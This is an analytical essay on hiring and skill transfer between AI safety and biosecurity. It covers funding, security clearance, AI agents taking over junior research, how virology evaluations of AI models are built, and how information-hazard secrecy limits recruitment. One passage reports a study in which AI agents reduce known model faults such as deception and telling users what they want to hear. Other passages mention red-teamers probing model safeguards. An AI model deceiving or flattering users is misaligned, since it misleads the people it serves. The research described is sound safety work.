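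These are individual advertisements for different kinds of work, so they aren't a basis for estimating an average for either field. At the trainee level, pay seems less of an obstacle. The ten-week *AIxBio Research Fellowship* in Cambridge, England, pays at a rate of £34,125 a year, plus housing, meals and travel. A new graduate could live on that, but a 40-year-old with a mortgage may not be able to take the time off.

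Biotechnology companies are now weaker competitors for staff than AI companies. American life-science employment fell by 0.3% in 2024, according to Bio.News' *Biotech workforce report*, after growing by 1.2% in 2023 and by an average of 4.5% a year in the five years before that. The share of firms reporting pay rises of 10% or more fell from 37% in the 2023 survey to 16% in the 2025 survey. One respondent in BioSpace's *Increasingly Competitive Job Market Worries, Frustrates Biopharma Professionals* feared that research leadership jobs had become almost impossible to find because so many scientists were out of work.

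Production workers, by contrast, may be scarce. Techtalent.ca's *Canada's Biomanufacturing Sector Faces 16,000-Worker Talent Gap* (2025) relays a training alliance's forecast that Canada will be short of 16,000 biomanufacturing workers by 2029, though the alliance has an interest in the result. If both accounts are right, a biosecurity employer should now find it easier to hire an experienced laboratory scientist than someone who knows how to run a vaccine plant.

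### Dependence on a few funders

An organisation can have spare supervisors but no money for trainees. If the field in the worked example could fund only 60 new posts a year, it would have 60 places, and extra supervisors wouldn't add more.

Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. It won't fund some kinds of project, and these may struggle to hire anyone, however much money is available overall. Zurek also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they have no time to look at them. More donations alone wouldn't fix that, because there are too few senior people to read grant proposals, just as there are too few to supervise junior researchers' experiments.

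Grantmaking teams can grow quickly. The funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size over the same period. This growth suggests that the capacity to absorb recruits isn't fixed, though it doesn't show whether the quality of decisions held up.

In biosecurity, the main funder, Coefficient Giving, appears to have more money than projects it wants to support. In 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced Snyder-Beattie on its podcast by saying that his programme there had given out hundreds of millions of dollars and wanted to give hundreds of millions more. First applications to the funder's spring 2026 call were limited to 500 words. Abbey, from its field-building team, knew of little training material on the four pillars and few programmes devoted only to biosecurity. She invited organisations to apply for money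 to run more.

Some organisations lack a secure budget even when their field has a rich funder. Before SecureBio advertised its two software jobs, a project leader there told interested engineers that he didn't know when it would hire, because that depended on funding and strategy. An employer in that position may turn away a good applicant and advertise the same job six months later. Because there are so few funders, one funder's decision can create or remove a noticeable share of the field's vacancies.

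### Government jobs and security clearance

Legal requirements limit who can fill many government posts. Zurek points out that some public institutions require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree. Policy staff usually also have to live near the government they want to influence, for example in Washington or Brussels. Employers told 80,000 Hours they couldn't find European citizens with AI knowledge, and these requirements are part of the reason such candidates are scarce.

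There may be a real shortage of eligible recruits for posts restricted by nationality and security clearance. A campaign that attracts 500 talented people worldwide may still not fill a post that only an American with a clearance can hold. The same applies to biosecurity, where defence and health ministries are responsible for much of the work.

Clearance also takes time, because the authorities have to investigate the candidate's background. A small think tank may be able to hire someone within weeks, while a candidate for classified work may accept another offer before the investigation ends. No one has published how many AI safety or biosecurity posts are delayed in this way, so we can't tell whether clearance is a major or minor cause of the shortage.

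Supervision matters in government too. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and that people learn this mostly by working with someone who already knows it. They wanted training programmes to place people directly in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which requires a host with enough time for each placement.

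### What AI agents do to junior jobs

Late in 2025, Teichman's interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to write whole features of a program. Senior engineers got more from these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted code that somebody had to rewrite later.

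The AI safety researchers in most demand at that time were people who could run experiments quickly on an established plan. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Teichman hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, but thought they were roughly right in direction.

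Experiments in 2026 support the first half of the forecast, that agents can take over much of the routine work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they had far more exciting research directions than researchers. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is a problem in alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours. According to Anthropic, they closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000, or $22 an agent-hour.

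In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Working in groups of five for up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tested them on small open models and read each other's results. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. On all seven faults that the people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

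The contest favoured the agents, because only they could revise their methods and because the winning method was the best of about 150. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents didn't need a senior researcher to direct them on problems like these. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour and estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing needed for training. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960 in model use, less than eight hours of one researcher's time.

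All of these faults have benchmarks that score a method automatically. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. A beginner would once have done the searching, which involves trying many variations on a set problem.

In the worked example, the field gains 50 places a year if agents save supervisors enough time to take three trainees each. If every supervisor instead replaces one trainee with a team of agents, the field loses 50 places a year and would later have fewer experienced people to supervise. Employers' expectations suggest the second outcome for junior technical jobs, but no one has yet published hiring figures that show it.

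### Whether judgement stays scarce

If employers still want people who can choose the right problem, they need to know how much of that choice AI can make. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. The researchers found the task hard too, with estimated agreement between them of only 53% before they discussed the proposals.

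*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature of four research areas up to 2025. They identified the tasks and general methods that researchers took up, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. This suggests that the models' ideas weren't better where they differed from the researchers'.

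MATS's interviewees said research taste was among the skills that would become more valuable. It includes choosing promising directions and setting priorities without constant guidance. Both studies suggest that experienced people are still better at it. This is bad for beginners, because employers currently judge the skill by what someone has already done.

### Whether physical biodefence is safer from automation

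Much of the four pillars plan concerns physical goods. An AI agent can find mask suppliers, compare their prices and draft a contract, but a person has to inspect the goods and check that the masks fit. MATS's stream on physical defences looks for fellows who will call experts, contact companies and build prototypes. A background in engineering or physical science may help but isn't required. Beginners can do useful work here that an AI agent cannot, and may need less expert supervision than people who design AI experiments.

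Physical work can be automated too, though. BioPharm International (2026) interviewed an industry analyst who has seen hiring difficulties in drug manufacturing for more than 15 years. Suppliers in that industry are under pressure to develop automated equipment that needs fewer workers. Such equipment takes years of investment and pays off mainly in large factories that repeat the same process, so it offers little to someone converting one office building into a shelter.

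A move into biosecurity also doesn't guarantee hands-on work. Only one of the streams on MATS's biosecurity track is mainly about physical defences. Most of the others involve testing AI models, analysing biological sequences or building computer models, and AI agents could change those jobs much as they are changing AI safety. If biosecurity offers any protection from this change, it is for people who do physical work, such as mechanical engineers, rather than for junior analysts who study pandemics on a computer.

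## Which specialist skills transfer

Programming transfers between biosecurity and AI safety because each field uses it for its own purposes. A project that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, for example, would need programmers even if AI posed no danger. Virology transfers less well, because an AI company hires virologists only because its models can answer some virology questions. A virologist who takes such a job is working in AIxBio, the small area where the fields meet, and would have to retrain for most other AI safety work. A list of job adverts does not show this difference, since both kinds of hire look like overlap between the fields.

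A good programmer can move between biosecurity and AI safety as needs shift, but a virologist's role at an AI company depends on the company's continued concern about biological risks. Recruiters who confuse these two cases will overestimate how freely people can move between the fields.

### Software and machine learning

In AI safety, software engineers write the programs that run experiments on models, record the results and catch errors. The closest equivalent in biosecurity is metagenomic detection, sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and searching it for unexpected pathogens. The detection project at SecureBio handles tens of billions of sequencing reads (short stretches of genetic code) a week. Much of the work of automating this analysis and keeping it running would be familiar to an engineer at a large web company.

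Jeff Kaufman was such an engineer. He rejoined Google in 2017 to earn money to donate, and announced his departure in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022). According to Effective Altruism's profile *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), he and his wife gave away half their income from 2009 to 2022, over $2 million. A conversation with someone from 80,000 Hours then changed his plans, and he came to think he could do more by using his skills directly. He now leads the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which has been renamed SecureBio Detection.

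Kaufman had not taken a biology class since ninth grade. He prepared by reading and by asking people in the field what it lacked, and he learned nearly all the biology he needed on the job. He also did a side project on air filtration, which he doesn't think helped much. The detection team appealed to him because it had good people and an important problem, but too little experience building things and working fast.

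Unlike many programmers, he was already a senior engineer, and he had written in public for years, which gave the team a fair idea of what to expect. He thinks the approach works only if enough of the team has real training in biology. His career is good evidence that an experienced engineer can switch fields, but it doesn't show much about a new graduate's chances.

*Software Engineering at SecureBio* (Kaufman, October 2025) advertised two software jobs that required no biology background. One, in Kaufman's own project, paid $110,000 to $150,000 a year and required applicants to cover three of nine technical areas. Seven of the nine are general skills such as programming, data analysis and cloud computing, so an applicant could meet this requirement without having worked with genetic sequences.

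The other job, *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, was on SecureBio's AI team and paid $70,000 to $115,000. It required one or two years of professional software work, some statistics and the ability to navigate unfamiliar code. A life sciences background was preferred but not required. The engineer would test new models' biological knowledge, notice strange results and pass them to experts, which divides the work much as Kaufman recommends. Someone who does this well could test a model's hacking ability or honesty with little retraining.

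SecureBio has since looked for more experienced people too, offering $180,000 to $245,000 in a 2026 advert for a *Senior Software Engineer, AI Benchmarking* with at least five years of software engineering experience. That post is more senior, so it doesn't show that the earlier one would now be harder to get.

Detection requires biological expertise as well as software skill, because somebody has to decide whether a sequence flagged by the system is dangerous. SecureBio's listing for that work, *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist*, requires a PhD in virology or in synthetic biology with viral models, or equivalent practical experience. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *The NAO is hiring for Partnerships, Response, Virology, and Wet* announced four more jobs when the project expanded from detecting threats to making sure somebody responds, and none of the areas in its title is software.

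Machine learning skills transfer well, though a newcomer has to learn what biological measurements mean and how they go wrong. Google DeepMind asks for knowledge of both machine learning and science in its *Research Engineer, CBRN* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) role. There is some evidence that the modelling itself needs little biology. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology two to three hours to find and use the pattern in a set of measurements, with little context.

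Anthropic gave the same task to its model Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's typical performance at predicting the measurements was above the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. So an AI safety researcher could probably learn this kind of modelling quickly, but a biosecurity employer may already be able to get much of it from an AI model.

### How a biological test of an AI model is built

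The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It measures whether a model can help with practical problems in laboratory virology, which people used to think they could learn to solve only by doing the work. It has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and it excludes explicitly hazardous material.

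Virologists write the questions, and other experts review them over several rounds until each is clear and difficult. Richard Moulange, the biosecurity policy specialist whom Wiblin interviewed, described the marking as harsh. A question may have about ten possible answers, perhaps one to five of them right, and a candidate who misses any right answer gets no mark.

To get a human score for comparison, the organisers asked virologists what they were expert in and gave each person only the questions on those subjects. The virologists averaged 22%. Teams of experts reached about 40%, and the best AI model in early 2025 about 45%. A nearly complete answer earns nothing, so a score of 22% doesn't mean that an expert is wrong about four-fifths of what happens in the laboratory. AI models are marked the same way, so the comparison is fair on that point. But Moulange acknowledged that a written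 test can't measure whether someone has steady hands.

Finally, engineers run the test on each new model, and their choices affect the result. Anthropic recently updated its software for this test so that newer models could use their settings for longer thinking. The update reversed the order of two models: Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55%, and Claude Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences between the models meaningful, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores might have thought they were.

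A company combines several such tests with exercises that people run. The table shows who did the main work for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model.

| Part of the evaluation | Who built it or took part | How it was judged |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Automatic score, compared with the experts' average |
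| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science | Automatic score |
| Modelling of biological data | Dyno Therapeutics | Comparison with laboratory measurements |
| Expert sessions with the model | Specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence | Experts' ratings on a fixed scale |
| Planning exercise in crop defence | Frontier Design Group, with five biologists and five AI specialists | Independent experts' ratings |

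In the expert sessions, each specialist worked with the model on a scenario and rated how much it helped, from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, more than two and a half times the experts' average, but experts who worked with it found it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the scarcest human specialists. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this conclusion depends mostly on sessions with people. As models become too capable for the written tests, companies seem to need biologists more, to assess what the tests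 miss.

Many of these biologists don't become AI company employees. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) described an Anthropic trial that compared people using a model with people using only the internet. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, in groups of 8 to 10, for up to two days, and Deloitte graded their work. A working scientist can take part in such a trial and return to the laboratory the same week. The institute listed no such trials at six other AI companies.

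### Virology and laboratory biology

In biosecurity, virologists develop medicines, study how diseases spread and judge the sequences that a detection system flags. In AI safety, they work mostly on AIxBio, where they write tests, question models and tell engineers whether an answer makes sense. The transferable skill is recognising bad science even when it is well written. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, wants its *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* to be able to separate scientifically meaningful results from those that are "merely plausible-sounding".

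The institute asks for a PhD in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The virologist must understand AI well enough to argue with machine-learning researchers, but needn't be one. That mostly means learning how test results can be misleading, for example when a model's score rises because of a flaw in the marking. Coding is optional at the institute, but Empllo's *Biological Safety Research Scientist*, a listing for a job at Anthropic, requires proficiency in Python along with a life sciences PhD or equivalent experience.

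It is less clear how specialised the biologist must be. In the crop-defence exercise in Anthropic's system card, five PhD biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts. The best of the microbiologists' teams beat one of the experts' teams on every measure.

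Five teams are too few to measure the difference. Anthropic calls the microbiologists "generalists", but they had doctorates in a neighbouring subject. The exercise therefore suggests that AI can help a biologist move between branches of biology, but doesn't show that a talented operations manager could do the same. The plant experts still noticed a trade-off that the model had missed, and in Anthropic's other sessions people who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

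### Policy and government experience

Policy staff in both fields find out what a government can do, draft proposals, and persuade officials and legislators to adopt them. 80,000 Hours thinks the skills are similar because both fields involve balancing the benefits of a new technology against its risks. Someone who knows how a budget passes or which committee matters can use that knowledge in either field.

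Advisers and officials who switch fields will have to learn about new institutions and make new contacts. A British AI adviser who moves into pandemic policy has to work with the health ministry, the health security agency and defence scientists, and learn the Biological Weapons Convention. A health official who moves into AI policy has to learn how AI companies decide whether to release a model, and how much of that process is voluntary.

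Richard Moulange worked on biosecurity and AI safety at the same time. He was senior AI policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a scientific contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*, and he moved to the British government on secondment after his interview in January 2026. He has proposed that AI companies give biodefence scientists early access to new models, with eligibility based partly on existing government vetting. To write this proposal, he had to understand model releases, security checks and how those scientists would use the access.

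His career is better evidence that AIxBio is a speciality than that people can move easily between the fields, since he has needed knowledge of both throughout. He also said that each side can know little about the other, and that he still meets experts in biosecurity or security studies who have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. He worries that oversimplified stories about a superintelligence killing everyone put off people who have studied biological weapons programmes for decades, whose help the field needs.

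AI companies now hire for this mix as well. In *Product Policy, Biosecurity Policy Manager*, OpenAI seeks people who have built partnerships linking technical policy, public health and biosecurity. Governments may be shorter of such people than companies are. The Connected Ideas Project's *Biotechnology's Most Needed Infrastructure* summarises an American commission's finding that most federal officials who shape biotechnology policy haven't taken a biology course since adolescence. An experienced official who learned some biology would therefore stand out.

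A security clearance also carries over. The British institute will sponsor its virologist for the higher level of vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. Someone who already has clearance from defence or intelligence work saves an employer in either field a long wait. Moulange said that people with deep national security experience were especially needed.

### Security and adversarial testing

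Adversarial testers look for weaknesses in a system by thinking like someone who wants to abuse it. AI companies use them to check a model's safeguards, and biosecurity organisations use them to check those of firms that sell synthetic genes. The habits are the same in both fields. Moulange called this a "security mindset" and said it includes discretion with dangerous information, a sense of what different attackers want and can do, and familiarity with ideas such as deterrence.

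Employers want an adversarial mindset for a wide range of jobs. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its safety analysts to think like someone trying to avoid detection. But the mindset isn't enough for a senior biological post. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes a suitable candidate as having at least eight years of technical CBRN experience and experience of running operations or programmes. The specialist decides how serious a reported weakness is, which a computer security expert couldn't judge without knowing the biology.

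The American government's AI testing institute, CAISI, organises its work in a similar way, with one team for the security of AI agents, another for hacking ability and a third for chemistry and biology. A tester could probably move between the first two more easily than into the third. A biodefence specialist who wants to test AI models must learn how models behave and how software teams fix faults, which is likely to take less time than gaining eight years of technical experience.

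### Forecasting and risk analysis

Risk analysts in both fields break a possible disaster into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and work out which precaution would help most. In the tournament that produced the extinction estimates cited by 80,000 Hours, participants also estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people by 2100. The medians for forecasters and specialists ranged from 4% to 10%. Experienced forecasters could take part without being biologists, so the method transfers, though it is still unknown whether their accuracy does too.

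Cost-benefit analysis also transfers. Moulange's think tank studied a rule requiring firms to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and found that it would be worth its cost even if only Britain adopted it. An economist who had studied safety rules for AI could have done much of that analysis, given a biologist's estimate of how much the screening would reduce the risk.

Getting usable estimates from specialists is often difficult. When three chemistry experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. An analyst has to find out whether they disagreed about the model, the task or the scale. That skill is useful in any field, but an analyst without subject knowledge may not know what to ask next.

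Companies employ people for threat modelling. One example is Google DeepMind's *Threat Modeler Lead, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives*, who models how someone might misuse AI, designs tests with research teams and deals with governments. The effective altruism opportunities board lists the job under both AI safety and biosecurity.

Experience running experiments on human subjects should also transfer. Trials that measure how much AI helps people need comparable groups, clear instructions and markers who don't know which group produced which answer. A psychologist or medical statistician would recognise most of the problems in running such trials. The British institute's chemistry and biology team already includes behavioural scientists. The American standards agency NIST has published draft guidance on these trials and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

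### Engineering, manufacturing and logistics

Work on masks, clean buildings and stockpiles mostly requires engineers, manufacturers and logistics managers, as the respirator project shows. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom 80,000 Hours cites, also expects the best defences against engineered pandemics to come from physics and engineering, because biology can produce pathogens that evade vaccines.

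Researchers at the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity estimated that stockpiling enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. Spending on that scale would create work for buyers, inspectors and warehouse managers in many countries. The American commission that worried about officials' knowledge of biology also found a shortage of trained technicians in biological manufacturing, partly because a qualification from one state may not satisfy an employer in another.

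AI safety has little use for these skills, although AI companies have a great deal. OpenAI's careers page lists 817 jobs, including some for supply-chain managers, electrical engineers and designers of robot parts, on teams such as Hardware, Datacenter Design and Robotics. A mechanical engineer choosing between OpenAI and a respirator project is therefore mostly choosing between building AI and protecting people from disease, and neither choice takes a recruit away from AI safety.

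An engineer can still enter AI safety by doing work other than engineering. The mechanical engineer on the mask project, for example, relied on general ability while briefly running METR, and returned to engineering after leaving AI safety. A factory manager with no interest in software or policy has an obvious job only in biosecurity.

### Who hires biosecurity specialists to work on AI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments all advertised for biosecurity specialists in 2026. For its *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation* role, Google DeepMind preferred candidates who were comfortable with basic coding and had tested AI models before. Britain's AI Security Institute also wanted a scientist to study specialised biological models (*Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*) and an engineer (*Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*).

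Pay differs widely. The Anthropic figure below comes from the company's job listing, *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), though Empllo's listing for the same job gives $245,000 to $285,000. The US government figure comes from CAISI's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, which uses the institute's earlier name.

| Employer and job | Background wanted | Advertised annual pay |
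|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, researcher in biological and chemical risk | Specialist in those risks | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming specialist | At least 8 years' technical CBRN experience | $158,400–320,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic, biological safety research scientist | Life sciences PhD or equivalent, and Python | $300,000 |
| AI Security Institute, virologist | PhD in virology or a related field, or equivalent | £65,000–145,000 |
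| CAISI, lead biologist | Degree in biology or a related subject, or equivalent, and relevant experience | $121,785–197,200 |

The American notice, from May 2026, says the agency has a "severe shortage of candidates" for such occupations. CAISI used the same sentence in a notice for a scientist to test biological AI models. In both notices, the sentence explains why the agency may use a faster hiring procedure, so it is weak evidence of a shortage of biologists in particular. The lead biologist also had to hold a top-level security clearance already, which would make candidates for almost any occupation look scarce.

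The institute, now CAISSI, employs only US citizens, and by 30 September 2026 it said that none of its teams, including chemistry and biology, was hiring. Applications for the British institute's virologist post had closed earlier that month, although the team expected to do much more testing over the following year. Both governments employ biosecurity specialists, but a biologist looking for work at the end of 2026 may therefore find more openings at the companies.

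### Whether AI jobs take biologists away from physical defences

A salary of $300,000 or more could tempt almost any biologist in a nonprofit, given that SecureBio's range for a senior post tops out at about $170,000. So few people work on worst-case biosecurity that even a few departures would be noticeable, though some of those people would only be moving to a different part of the problem.

No one seems to have traced where these employers' biologists came from. The job adverts suggest that AI companies compete little with physical-defence projects directly, because the companies want virologists and microbiologists while mask and building projects mostly want engineers. Competition is stronger for people who judge suspicious sequences or develop medicines. SecureBio's detection project, the British institute and Anthropic all ask for a doctorate in virology or a closely related field,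 or equivalent experience.

Physical defence projects could still lose staff who aren't biologists. A project manager or policy adviser who could organise a respirator stockpile may prefer to run a testing programme at an AI company. Wiblin suggested in the interview that good scientists who are also entrepreneurial must be in enormous demand. Moulange agreed that a shortage of people was a large part of what held back new defensive technology, and said that a friend about to found a company in AI and biology was one of very few founders he knew.

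Some hires by AI companies probably add to biosecurity. A university virologist who had never considered working on pandemics leaves no gap in the small biosecurity field by joining an AI company. Contract work takes less from the field than hiring its specialists does. Some AI company staff also work on defence. *Our approach to bioresilience* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes such work at Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. For now, the risk of AI companies drawing people away from biosecurity looks real for virologists, plausible for managers and small for engineers. Employers could test this by publishing the previous jobs of the biosecurity specialists they hire.

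### How far each skill carries

The ratings below are judgements based on job adverts and a few careers, because nobody has tracked how a group of people who switched fields fared.

| Skill | Degree of transfer | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | High in both directions | Enough biology to understand the data, and expert colleagues to judge the results |
| Machine learning | Fairly high | What biological measurements mean and how they go wrong |
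| Virology and laboratory biology | High within AIxBio, low for the rest of AI safety | How AI tests work and mislead, and sometimes coding |
| Policy and government | High in both directions | New agencies, laws and contacts, and some technical knowledge |
| Security and adversarial testing | High for the mindset, low for senior biological posts | Years of biological or chemical experience, or knowledge of AI systems for those coming from biodefence |
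| Forecasting and risk analysis | High for methods | Enough subject knowledge to question experts well |
| Engineering, manufacturing and logistics | High from industry into biosecurity, low into AI safety | Protective standards and emergency planning for biosecurity, or a different kind of job for AI safety |

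## How openly biosecurity can recruit

Recruiters in worst-case biosecurity often explain only part of the threat, because a detailed account of how a disease could kill billions might also help an attacker. But an engineer who is thinking of leaving a good job to make masks will want to know what the masks are for. If recruiters say too little, the engineer may decide that the danger is imaginary, or believe in it and still not know what to work on.

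Specialists call this kind of knowledge an information hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) follows Bostrom in defining the term as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Information can be hazardous even if it doesn't explain how to make a weapon. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian) cites a 1999 email in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

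Secrecy can backfire too. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who believed they had found a new toxin that existing treatments couldn't counter. They withheld its genetic sequence, so few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the toxin, their results contradicted the finding that existing treatments didn't work.

How dangerous a fact is also depends on who might use it, and a public recruitment post can reach both sophisticated and unskilled attackers. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know the easy discoveries already, so publishing those mostly helps defenders. But if they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy idea may give most of them one they would never have had.

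Lewis and colleagues, writing about research, advise disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Their advice also suits recruiters, because a newcomer needs to know much less than an attacker does, namely that the danger is credible and what work is available.

### How caution can shrink a field

The first effect of caution is a lack of public research questions. In its 2020 report on catastrophic biological risks, 80,000 Hours advised outsiders to take care with original research and to leave decisions about risky topics to people already in the field. A list of projects suitable for outsiders was "in development", and interested readers had to get in touch. Students who didn't know whom to ask, or were reluctant to ask, had little to start on.

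Knowledge then builds up where newcomers can't see it. In a reply to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, someone who works in the field complained that much of its knowledge is in private Google Docs, Slack and Signal chats. The same person admitted to having dozens of unpublished ideas and drafts for blog posts, so caution is not the only reason this knowledge goes unpublished.

Newcomers therefore depend on personal conversations. In the 2023 post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, Nadia, a researcher whose work Open Philanthropy funded, wrote that the funder in effect controlled all biosecurity community-building in the effective altruism movement. She wrote that its staff were unusually cautious and too short of time to teach newcomers one to one how to judge a threat or an intervention.

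People who know the staff have a large advantage in such a system because they hear the reasoning behind a decision and can argue with it, while outsiders can only repeat the conclusion. A biosecurity researcher quoted in the post said that some junior people fixate on a "gospel" of approved ideas, and was tired of being asked whether they would work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light. People who know the staff also benefit when employers prefer candidates recommended by a trusted colleague.

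### What insiders say it cost

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* gives eleven experts' views on managing information hazards. All were at least mid-career, and they included government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. Four clearly wanted more openness, one argued for saying things publicly only when absolutely necessary, and the rest fell in between.

When one of the four experts entered the field, they found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because nobody would spell it out. This expert had also met many early-career researchers who worried that their own work could be misused. Some didn't know that anyone worked on the problem, and others couldn't get into the field because they didn't know the right people.

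Another expert thought that excessive secrecy did more harm than carelessness, and that it was worst for people one or two levels below the top. They couldn't set priorities without a detailed picture of their job, and many found this demoralising. The expert also said that a few people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence, and that they made too many errors on subjects the expert could check to justify so much trust.

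Tyler John took a similar view in the discussion of *AIxBio looks pretty bad*. A reader suggested that people choose AI over biology largely because information-hazard concerns have left few good routes into worst-case biology, and John agreed that these concerns had "smothered a lot of talent development". An organiser who replied to Nadia's post said that members of their group, including biologists and engineers who might have suited the work, dismissed biosecurity because they couldn't see the scenarios that worried specialists.

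This evidence is all testimony, and nobody has counted the candidates who gave up because they couldn't find out enough. People who felt shut out also have more reason to write about it than people who found a mentor in their first week. The field's silence has causes besides information hazards. A biosecurity grantmaker at Effective Giving told Nadia that the time it takes to publish, relations with donors and public relations also stood in the way of openness, and seemed easier to overcome. One of the anonymous experts said that people often keep quiet about foreign weapons programmes for diplomatic reasons. Still, insiders with different jobs describe the same difficulty, and even the defenders of caution concede it. Bakerlee and Alexanian write that caution makes it harder for new people to work out what is going on, and call the effect on the field's thinking "awful".

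### The case for caution

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for beginners, and a 2024 version went to people on BlueDot Impact's pandemics course. They advise readers not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, to use well-known historical examples and to consult others before acting. Their best argument is that if 24 people independently think of something dangerous and keep quiet, a twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly.

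Biosecurity can recruit people who are just as careful as its existing members and still make a leak much more likely if the recruits learn its secrets. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everybody because anyone can act alone. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 40% if 25 people know the secret and about 87% if 100 do.

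Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that delaying the publication of a dangerous idea can be valuable even if someone else will publish it eventually. They point out that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten. If it becomes known today, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. They put the increase at 2.5 percentage points. But if 5% is the design's share of the risk, the total rises by only 2.5% of its original size, for example from 2% to 2.05%. That is much less alarming, but it is still a lot of harm for one careless post to cause.

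They also doubt that newcomers gain much from knowing the details of specific threats, because the best response is often something the field already wants, such as masks or cleaner air. In their own experience, knowing about historical weapons programmes and published research was enough to decide what to work on.

People who come from software may find these habits especially strange. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), a post by someone with a software background who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, explains the difference. A computer security researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the company, waits perhaps 90 days and then publishes the details. The company can fix its product, and users can protect themselves fairly easily. Biology has no equivalent company, a specific fix can take years, and a general one may be impossible. A talented programmer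 who enjoys breaking systems and publishing the results may therefore be a risky recruit until somebody explains why the rules differ.

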